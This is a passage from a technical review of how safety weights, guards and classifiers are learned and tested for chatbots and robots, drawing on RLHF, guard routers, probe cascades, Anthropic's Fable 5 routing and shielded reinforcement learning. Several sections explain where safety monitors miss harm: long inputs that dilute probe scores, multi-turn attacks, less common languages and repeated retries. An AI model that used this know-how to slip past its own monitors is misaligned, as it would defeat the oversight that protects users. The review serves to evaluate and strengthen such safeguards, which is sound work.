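Nobody tells the gate what the right weights are. It learns from pairs in which one answer is marked as better, by minimising

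−log σ(β(R_chosen − R_rejected))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a learned scale. The loss falls as the better answer's lead grows. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

Suppose there are only two objectives, with weight w on safety and 1 − w on helpfulness. A dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a cautious one scores 0.3 and 0.9. The cautious answer gets the higher weighted score only if w is above 0.46. If people prefer the cautious answer, training raises w.

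The gate is trained to match fixed preferences, so it avoids the collapse in the delegation example, where the outer loop minimised its own weighted loss. But it can still learn a safety weight, w, that is too low. If the preferred answer is safer by ΔS and more helpful by ΔH, its score exceeds the other answer's by wΔS + (1 − w)ΔH, which rises with w only if ΔS is larger than ΔH. Training on a pair in which the preferred answer is 0.1 safer and 0.5 more helpful therefore lowers w, even though people chose the safer answer. A kind of dangerous prompt gets a high safety weight only if the training data contain enough pairs with similar prompts in which ΔS is larger than ΔH.

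On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 92.2 for safety, while the ordinary reward model it started from scored 87.8. The comparison doesn't include a version that combines the same 19 ratings using fixed weights, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed.

*RUBAS* (2026), which presents a method for training safer AI agents, compares letting a judge model choose new weights for each task with having it use one fixed set. Choosing weights for each task brought no benefit in this comparison. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most one point.

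Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* that learned weights often generalise poorly and need recalibrating for each new dataset. They give each of ten safety rules a fixed weight, which is lower when the rule's ratings are spread more evenly over the scale. On one dataset, the correlation between this evenness and a rule's accuracy in predicting human preferences was −0.96. However, a rule that gave every answer the same rating would get the highest weight under this formula, while contributing nothing to any comparison.

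Other methods let the weights vary. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a trained selector picks the most relevant safety rules for each prompt and pair of answers, which effectively gives all other rules a weight of zero.

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method for models that handle images as well as text, learns from explicit weight labels. GPT-4o rated each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness and chose one of five weightings for the two ratings, repeating the process five times. The resulting reward model's weighted score ranked 96.3% of clearly different pairs correctly, compared with 79.1% for a model with a single output. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o may itself misjudge a danger.

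Wen and colleagues' way of combining the five annotations is also risky, because it shifts the weight towards whichever quality the annotations agree on more. If all five agree that an answer is helpful but disagree about whether it is harmful, the safety weight goes down. Kim and colleagues' safety filter instead rejects a setting when its networks disagree about the danger.

### One multiplier for every prompt

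*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses one model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, this gives the same constrained problem as for robots, with average helpfulness as the reward and average harm as the cost. *Safe RLHF* applies a single Lagrange multiplier λ to all prompts instead of using a gate. During training, λ rises or falls with a moving average of the cost model's outputs.

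As with robots, a limit on the average lets λ fall even if a few prompts lead to very harmful answers. But every prompt gets the same safety weight, so a gate's mistakes about unfamiliar prompts can't occur. The cost model can still fail to detect the harm, and a correct λ then multiplies a cost that is too low.

In RLHF, the gate's weights and λ act only during training, so correcting them later doesn't change a finished chatbot. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead keeps the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer. A wrong trade-off then affects answers immediately, but developers can correct it without retraining the model.

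### Routers and staged checks

Many chatbots also have a guard, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or harmful. Large guards take a lot of computing power to run. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to decide at runtime whether a small guard is enough. They ran a one-billion-parameter guard and an eight-billion-parameter guard on labelled examples, and marked an example as hard if only the larger guard classified it correctly. The router learned to recognise hard examples from the small guard's internal signals.

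The published precision, recall and example counts give the following error rates.

| | WildGuardMix prompts: missed | False alarms | ToxicChat: missed | False alarms | HarmBench: missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard | 31% | 12% | 45% | 15% | 14% | 26% |
| Large guard | 35% | 4% | 50% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| Router | 32% | 4% | 43% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The router took about half as long as the large guard and made similar errors. Compared with the small guard, the large one mainly raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more harmful cases on two of the three benchmarks, so sending a request to a bigger model is not always the cautious choice.

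The router can also miss the same harmful requests as the small guard, because it relies on the small guard's internal signals. If those signals look alike for a harmful request and a harmless one, the guard passes the harmful request and the router doesn't send it to the larger guard. Lee and colleagues tried giving the router signals from a separate text model instead, but the router overfitted badly. They also warn that the router may choose poorly if its training data are less varied than real requests.

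Staged checks have a similar weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses little compute and has two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold count as harmless, those that score above the upper one count as harmful, and only those in between go to a language model that uses more compute.

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive and the low-compute detector wrongly clears 100 of them. It sends the other 900 to the model that uses more compute. If that model catches 99% of them, the system stops 891. Even a perfect second model would stop only 900, because the 100 cleared requests never reach it.

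Developers can reduce this loss by making the lightweight first check very sensitive, since a false alarm there only uses some extra computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this in a system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real traffic, a lightweight probe reading the model's internal signals sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, while the other 94.5% were checked only by the probe. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, fewer than one in 100 of those sent to the stronger classifier.

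The probe still makes up 55% of the final score after that, so a low probe score can partly offset a high score from the stronger classifier. This may be worthwhile, because the two made less similar mistakes than a pair of ordinary classifiers did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious way past the system. That is good evidence that the system resists deliberate attack, but it doesn't measure what share of harmful exchanges in ordinary traffic goes undetected.

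### Claude Fable 5

At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used classifiers to choose which model answered each request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to attempts to copy the model's abilities went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the classifiers were right to flag, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

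Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, because a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer, while a miss gives a possible attacker the stronger model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", and it works much like constraint tightening in a predictive controller. The post also acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content.

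Anthropic has since tightened some of Fable 5's safeguards and loosened others. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. In August, it rewrote the rules for the biology classifier, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. It also reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no miss rate before or after the change.

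The design is still in use in December 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 check every request, along with any files and search results that the model reads. Blocked biology requests now usually go to Opus 5, and blocked requests for offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. It still reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, so better classifiers can apparently reduce false alarms without narrowing the margin.

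### Very long conversations

If a detector scores each word and averages the scores, it can miss a harmful request in a long text. Suppose harmful words score 5, harmless ones score −1, and the detector flags any average above 0. A prompt with 100 words of each kind averages 2, so the detector flags it. If the same 100 harmful words sit among 900,000 harmless ones, the average is almost −1, so the detector doesn't flag the prompt.

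Kramár and colleagues tested this by placing requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or within large amounts of code. They also wrote conversations that became harmful over several turns. They trained most of their probes without very long inputs.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
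| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring short passage | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 55% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

The ordinary attention probe, which takes a weighted average, missed 88% of long attacks. If it were the first stage of a cascade and cleared every input that scored below the same threshold, at most 12% of long attacks could reach the next check, although Gemini 2.5 Flash alone catches 94%. A real cascade would use a lower threshold and miss fewer attacks.

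Training on long inputs solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much. Scoring short passages and taking the highest score worked almost as well without long training data. However, this method can raise too many false alarms, because a longer text offers more chances for a high score. One probe that used it caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

A lack of training examples can't fully explain the multi-turn results. The probes' training data included multi-turn attacks, yet the probes in the table still missed 26% to 36% of new ones.

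### Less common languages

The evidence on languages is more mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put 315 harmful requests to 16 language models in ten languages. They varied the models' randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every request ten times. The experiment tested the models' own refusals, not a separate guard.

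GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected if they had received little safety training in those languages. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These included every Grok configuration, which together gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the request explained very little of this. With a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English, but more of these were GPT models and fewer were Grok. Which models are weakest in English therefore seems to depend partly on the requests.

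Answers also varied more from one attempt to the next in languages with little training text, which helps anyone who can keep trying. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Guards can also be too strict with unfamiliar text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a guard's estimate of danger. Its training data are designed to remove this shortcut, and its evaluation on 17 languages counts false alarms and misses separately. *CREST* (2025) trains a guard on 13 widely used languages and relies on similarities between languages to cover 100, so the guard has no safety examples for the other 87.

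Difficult subject matter, like an unfamiliar script, can lead a classifier to flag harmless questions. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26.05% of those from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

### Where the comparison with control systems fails

A car can measure its distance from an obstacle and record a collision, but a chatbot usually cannot measure harm directly because any harm happens later, when someone acts on its answer. In Safe RLHF, dual ascent therefore holds the cost model's output near the limit rather than the harm itself.

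Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a successful attack on a model's safeguards is. It proposed scoring each attack on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can use it to cause real harm, and how easy it is to find.

Without such a scale, even an explicit weight is hard to interpret. To set their detectors' thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because harmful requests are rare, a single miss can still count as much as many false alarms. It counts as much as 100 if one request in 1,000 is harmful, and as much as 10,000 if one in 100,000 is. The effective weight on each missed attack therefore depends on how common attacks are, which developers can only estimate.

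The same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on who writes them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier whose only input is the conversation may be unable to distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner. Anthropic's programmes for verified researchers supply some of the missing information by checking who is asking.

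## Limiting, correcting and testing a learned weight

The simplest protection against a safety weight that is too low is a fixed minimum, which the software uses whenever the network's output falls below it. This check runs outside the network, so it works however badly the network generalises and whatever false data it receives.

A floor keeps the safety weight from falling below a set value. How high that value must be depends on how much reward the policy can gain by breaking the rules. In the first section's example, exceeding a limit by 5 units brought in 12 units of reward, so any weight above 12/5 = 2.4 removes the incentive to exceed it. More generally, if a violation never gains more than G units of reward and always has a cost of at least c, a floor above G/c is high enough. Here c is the cost the policy acts on, so if a cost critic predicts half the true cost, the floor has to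 be twice as high, and if it predicts no cost, no floor helps.

A floor high enough for every situation can also make the network pointless by leaving it little to decide. The car's floor would have to be 8 to handle the dark patch in the first section, even though 0.125 is enough for obstacles in clear view.

A minimum weight also matters during training. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) multiplies a safety weight by a factor above 1 when too few recent samples are safe and by a factor below 1 otherwise, within a fixed minimum and maximum. The weight therefore shrinks throughout a long safe period and then needs time to recover. With steps of 5%, it takes 142 updates to climb from 0.001 to 1, but only 48 from 0.1. The paper allows a minimum of zero, which is a bad choice because a weight of zero stays at zero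 whatever the factor. Yu and colleagues put a cap on their multiplier network, but a cap does not prevent weights from being too low.

A filter's decay parameter α needs a ceiling instead of a floor, because larger values are more aggressive. The car's brakes support a smaller α at higher speeds, so the ceiling has to depend on the state.

### Proving a range of settings safe in advance

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives such limits by proof. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point. It may accelerate only if its brakes could still stop it in time after one more control cycle of acceleration. An expert writes this rule with uncertain quantities, such as the slope of the track, as parameters. The expert then uses a proof assistant to prove that the rule keeps the train safe as long as the bounds on those parameters are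 true. At runtime, a shield checks every action the learned controller proposes and brakes instead if the rule forbids it.

The bounds start cautious, and measurements gradually relax them. Suppose the car's designers know only that its brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² on any road. At 20 m/s, the car must then allow 67 metres for stopping. The car can measure its braking, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that a new bound is wrong, so the bound must lie 4.75 standard deviations below the measured value. A single measurement of 4.5 m/s² gives a bound of 2.1, which is below the default of 3, so the car keeps the default. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so an average of 4.5 gives a bound of 4.0, and the car needs to allow only 50 metres.

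A learned policy can choose which measurements to combine and how much of the permitted failure probability to assign to each new bound. If it chooses badly, the train runs slower than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. To preserve the guarantee, the framework hides the measured values from the policy, which could otherwise discard all but the most favourable ones.

The proof also requires that tightening the bound never makes a safe state unsafe. This rules out the car's problem at 50 metres, where lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 left its filter with no permissible command. The proof covers every sequence of permitted bounds, while each set in the catalogue of controller weights had only passed a test on its own.

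Feng and colleagues compared learning agents that had no shield, a shield with fixed bounds, or an adaptive shield. Neither shielded version crashed in training or testing.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed bounds | Return, adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing one hill repeatedly | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
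| Train on varied, smoother tracks | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Adaptive bounds recovered most or all of the return lost with fixed bounds. Adaptation can be essential. With fixed bounds, for example, the robot never crossed the bridge because it could never determine where the bridge was.

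The safety claim depends mainly on the proof. On each kind of varied track, three training runs gave at least 12,000 episodes without a crash, which alone is consistent with a crash rate of one in 4,000 episodes. The theorem's bound for those tasks is one in ten million. It holds only if the real environment matches the model, including the assumed limit on how quickly the slope can change. A car that measures its brakes on dry asphalt and then drives onto ice violates the assumption behind its bound, unless the model allows for such changes.

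### Returning to a cautious default

The train leaves its cautious setting only when it has evidence, so it stays cautious if it fails to gather any. Many systems do the reverse and use the network's weight unless a detector flags the input as unfamiliar. If the detector misses an unfamiliar input, the system keeps using a weight that may be badly wrong.

Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of these but also 5% of familiar ones. In a million situations, it catches 900 unfamiliar ones, misses 100 and raises about 50,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine, so the operators have a strong reason to make it less sensitive.

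Even when the detector works, a fallback protects only as well as its default does in that system and situation. Braking to a standstill protects a train on a clear track, but it is dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway and impossible for an aeroplane in flight. The switch to the default also has to come early enough, which Online Adaptive CBF's fallback doesn't ensure.

### What conformal calibration promises

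Conformal calibration uses recorded cases to set both a detector's threshold for "unfamiliar" and the size of error a margin must allow for. It set the heating margins and the disagreement threshold in earlier sections.

Suppose engineers record how far the car overshoots its predicted stopping point in 19 stops. If the next stop comes from the same mix of conditions, each of the 20 stops is equally likely to be the worst. The next stop therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the recorded overshoots, so using the largest one as the margin gives 95% coverage. As with the heating margins, the only assumption is that the order of the cases doesn't matter, which statisticians call exchangeability.

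High coverage needs many records. A failure probability of one in a million takes at least 999,999.

The guarantee is an average over the recorded mix, so it can fail completely in a rare condition. Suppose 197 of 199 recorded stops were on dry roads, with overshoots of up to 1 metre, and the other two were on wet roads, with overshoots of 10 metres. The 95% margin is the 190th smallest overshoot, so it is at most 1 metre. It covers at least 95% of stops drawn from that mix, but on a rainy day the car would exceed it at every stop. Calibrating a separate 95% margin for wet roads would take at least 19 wet stops. More records of other roads don't help with a condition that nobody recorded, such as black ice.

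Software can recalibrate as it runs, widening the margin when too many errors exceed it. This handles gradual change, but only after some errors have exceeded the old margin.

### Correcting the weight from violations

The weight itself can be corrected in the same way. The system counts how often it breaks its limit and raises the weight when that happens too often. The policy has to respond to the new weight at once, so it takes the weight as an input, as in the patrolling robot of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. Their robot changed sites as soon as the weight passed the point at which the robot should move. Standard training would have to relearn the policy, which took about 8,000 more rounds in the same patrol problem.

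They prove that the robot meets its requirements on average in the long run, provided that some policy can meet them all with room to spare. Under the update rule, each unit of shortfall adds η to the multiplier, so if the multiplier starts at zero, the total shortfall can't exceed the multiplier's current value divided by η. With η at 0.01 and a multiplier that never passes 5, the total is at most 500 steps, or 0.25% of the 200,000 steps in each of the paper's test runs. In those tests a robot had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met the requirements. A larger η speeds up the correction but proportionally increases the loss of reward that the theorem allows.

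Unlike a temporary shortfall in visits, a crash does harm. Suppose the car meets an obstacle at 50 metres on every trip, its weight starts at 0.05, η is 0.02 and the limit is one crash per 1,000 trips. Each crash raises the weight by almost 0.02, and each safe trip lowers it by 0.00002. The car hits the first obstacle at 12 m/s and the second at 7 m/s. The weight is then about 0.09, which is enough to stop the car, and it drifts down for some 500 trips until the car touches an obstacle again. After that, the car has one gentle collision in every 1,000 trips, which is the rate the limit permits. Limiting near misses instead of crashes would make the first violations less harmful, but only for dangers that cause near misses before they cause accidents.

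*Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, Seoul National University, 2023) uses predicted cost instead of counted violations. Each training episode uses a random multiplier, so that one policy learns the whole range from cautious to fast. Because a higher multiplier never makes an optimal policy less safe, the robot can find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving the range, using a cost critic each time to check whether the predicted cost is above the limit.

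Researchers trained a simulated robot with eight hazards, then tested it with four and again with twelve. One version set its multiplier using stored training states, and the other used the robot's latest states.

| Source of the multiplier | Four hazards: reward | Cost | Twelve hazards: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored training states | 24.2 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| Latest states | 25.8 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 33.2 |

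The second version adapted in the right direction, but only slightly. Its cost among twelve hazards was still almost twice its cost among four. On a real wheeled robot, the method had a cost of 3.7, compared with 17.6 to 27.6 for three other methods, with similar reward. In a crowded simulation, its cost was only slightly lower than that of the best of them, at 68.4 compared with 69.8.

This version reacts to the critic's prediction, so it can respond before anything goes wrong. But if the critic underestimates cost in a new place, the search settles on a multiplier that is too low. Lee and colleagues add a training term that raises the predicted cost of actions missing from the stored data, which should reduce this risk.

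Neither method helps much with rare states, because each adjusts one multiplier for everything. If a fleet meets a hazard once in 100,000 trips, it gets feedback about that hazard only that often, and the safe trips in between push the multiplier down. *BEE* (2026) adjusts a separate multiplier for each state. A person steps in to correct the robot while it learns, and the multiplier becomes large in states where the policy disagrees with the corrections and stays near zero elsewhere. The person can prevent harm by stepping in early enough. The method still depends on the robot reaching the state while someone is watching. New corrections kept revealing new disagreements, so the violation rate levelled off well above zero.

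### Tightening before a violation

Other methods try to recognise that conditions have changed before the limit is broken. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) infers the change from the robot's recent movements. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions. Refitting the weights to recent movements takes little computing, and the new weights give a short description of the current friction, mass and gravity. A shield then predicts the result of several candidate actions and subtracts a margin for prediction error, set by conformal prediction, from each predicted distance to danger. It chooses among the actions that still have some distance left, or takes the least unsafe action if none do.

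During training, these physical settings varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. Combined with a training term that discourages unsafe actions, the shield kept violations low and reward high, even compared with methods that received the true settings as inputs. The shield intervened in 7% to 29% of cases, depending on the task.

The accompanying theorem is weaker than it may look. It limits the average rate of violations to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε reflects how often the shield fails to find a safe action. With δ at 2%, the limit is 2% if ε is zero but 11.8% if ε is 10%. Kwon and colleagues point out that guaranteeing an ε of zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. The theorem also assumes that the margin still covers errors after the change, which is the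 point in doubt. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the data used to train the model cover extreme conditions poorly.

The shield also usually checks only one or two steps ahead. At 20 m/s and ten steps a second, a car travels 4 metres in two steps but needs 40 metres to stop. For anything heavy and fast, the check would have to cover the whole stopping distance.

Inference of this kind needs some movement under the new conditions. A driver who has not braked since the rain started has little evidence about the brakes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to act earlier, by forecasting how far conditions will shift. The system compares the forecast with a recovery capacity, based on past shifts after which violations soon returned to a tolerable level. If the ratio ρ of the two is above 1, it lowers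 the highest predicted risk it accepts from τ to

τ − k(ρ − 1)

With τ = 0.5 and k = 0.2, a forecast shift of twice the capacity lowers the accepted risk to 0.3.

In a simulated motorway merge, violations in the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic fell from 6.9% of steps to 4.4%. The forecasts are unlikely to be the reason. The traffic had an even chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes, and such random changes are hard to forecast. Violations fell by a similar amount, from 7.0% to 4.0%, in a later window from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change. The system may have become more cautious all the time. Tomashevskiy doesn't report how well the cars performed their task, so any effect of that caution on performance is unknown.

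Of the three approaches, the proved shield is the safest in an unfamiliar situation because it relaxes only when it has evidence. It is also the hardest to build, since someone has to write and prove a model. Inferring the change takes less work from the designer but can go wrong in situations where the model is wrong. Forecasting has yet to be shown to be worthwhile, and showing this would require changes that give some warning.

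### Comparing with the best constant weight

A weighting network is worth its risks only if it does better than a well-chosen constant. Spoor and colleagues' experiments are a useful model for this test, although they used a single multiplier for all states. For each of eight tasks and two cost limits, they selected the best of the fixed multipliers they had tried and compared it with ordinary dual ascent and a PID controller.

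| Result in 16 settings | Fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost above the limit | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Highest return among methods within the limit | 2 | 7 | 6 |

In the remaining setting, all three exceeded the limit. The winner often changed with the limit, even within one task, so a comparison at a single limit can favour either side. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits, some where safety greatly reduces performance and some where it reduces it little.

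The constant did poorly partly because the value chosen for a given limit could miss that limit. In one task with a limit of 25, the multiplier selected for that limit produced a cost of only 4.75. The automatic methods came close to the full curve of cost and return that constants can achieve, but were not consistently better. They mostly saved the work of finding a good constant, which can be substantial, as the study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time.

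A weighting network should have to beat that curve by causing less harm than any constant weight at the same average reward, with the same learning algorithm and amount of training. Developers should also compare it with a simple formula where one exists. For the car with a clear view, 200/D² gives the right weight at 20 m/s without any training.

In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) plans a test of this kind for the delegation design analysed earlier, in which an outer loop trains the weighting network on its own weighted loss. The paper has no results yet, but Sun lists the outcomes that would count against the method. One is that a fixed weight of 0.5 achieves a combined safety and efficiency score within 1% of the score achieved with the learned weight. Committing to this in advance is good practice, but 0.5 may be a poor choice of constant. The plan also includes training policies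 at fixed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so comparing the learned weight with the best of these five would require hardly any extra work.

The plan also bars a medical agent from handing over more than 70% of its authority when the patient's severity score is above 20. This hard limit could produce good safety figures however poor the learned weight is. The version with a constant weight keeps the limit, so comparing the two versions would show what the network adds.

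### Checking the weight against danger

The learned weight can be too low where it needs to be high, even when overall results are good. Sun proposes to check for this by testing whether the weight rises with the severity score across 8,850 hospital admissions. This test is crucial for this design because the earlier analysis suggests that the outer loop can drive the weight to zero in the most dangerous cases.

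The pass mark is too low, though. Sun requires a positive rank correlation with a p-value below 0.01. With 8,850 cases, a correlation of about 0.03 is enough, so a weight that barely responds to severity would pass. The plan's financial test is better because it requires a difference of a useful size. The average weight during the market crash of February and March 2020 must exceed the 2018 average by at least 0.15. The training data end in 2017, so this also deliberately tests the weight on a rare event, but only a single one.

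Even a perfect correlation would not show that the weight is high enough. If a network outputs exactly half the weight the car needs at every distance, its output still ranks all the situations correctly, but the car brakes half as hard as it should and hits every obstacle at 14 m/s, whether it starts 40 metres away or 200. A more useful test is to try several weights in a simulator for each test state, find the smallest one that prevents harm, and report how often the network's output is below it and by how much.

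The measure of danger should depend as little as possible on the network's inputs and training signals. Sun's severity score probably uses some of the same laboratory values as the network, so one wrong value could distort both. The patient's outcome over the following days would be a more independent check. For a car, measured stopping distances are better than the cost critic that trained the weight.

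### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this is about 5%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n.

The bound applies to the mix of situations in the trials. A state that occurs once in 100,000 trials has only a 1% chance of appearing among 1,000, so the test provides almost no evidence about failures in that state. The next table gives the number of failure-free trials in that state needed to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below a target.

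| Target failure rate in the rare state | Trials started in the state | Ordinary trials, if 1 in 100,000 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 30 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 billion |

Testers can easily run 3,000 simulated trials that start in the rare state, but running 300 million ordinary trials is usually difficult. The rare-state trials, like extra training examples, must start early enough for the system to prevent the harm.

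Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more trials than bounding the failure rate of one. Developers need about 23,500 trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a network has halved a failure rate of 2 in 1,000.

Trials of one trained policy are also weak evidence about the next one. Spoor and colleagues found that results varied widely between training runs, so a method that meets its limit on average can still produce policies that exceed it. They ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. If ten training runs all produce safe policies, up to 26% of future runs could still produce unsafe ones, at 95% confidence. With three runs, the number Kwon and colleagues used and Sun plans to use, up to 63% could. Developers should therefore test the particular policy they intend to use, and test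 again after retraining.

Finally, testers should break down the results by how rare each situation was in training. Suppose a car with a learned weight crashes on 1 in 10,000 trips in common situations and on half of all trips in a rare situation, which makes up 1 in 100,000 trips. A car with a constant weight crashes on 1.2 in 10,000 trips in every situation. Over 100,000 trips, the car with the learned weight crashes about 10.5 times and the other car 12 times, so the learned weight looks better overall. If a hard winter makes the rare situation 100 times as common, the car with the learned weight crashes about 60 times and the other car still crashes 12 times.

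Developers can group test states by how many similar states the network was trained on. For each group, they can report the number of trials, the number of failures and the share of weights that were too low. The groups should not mix opposite conditions. In their main results outside the training range, Kwon and colleagues pool very low and very high values of friction and the other settings, and they add obstacles at the same time, so a reader can't tell from the averages whether the shield worked on slippery floors.
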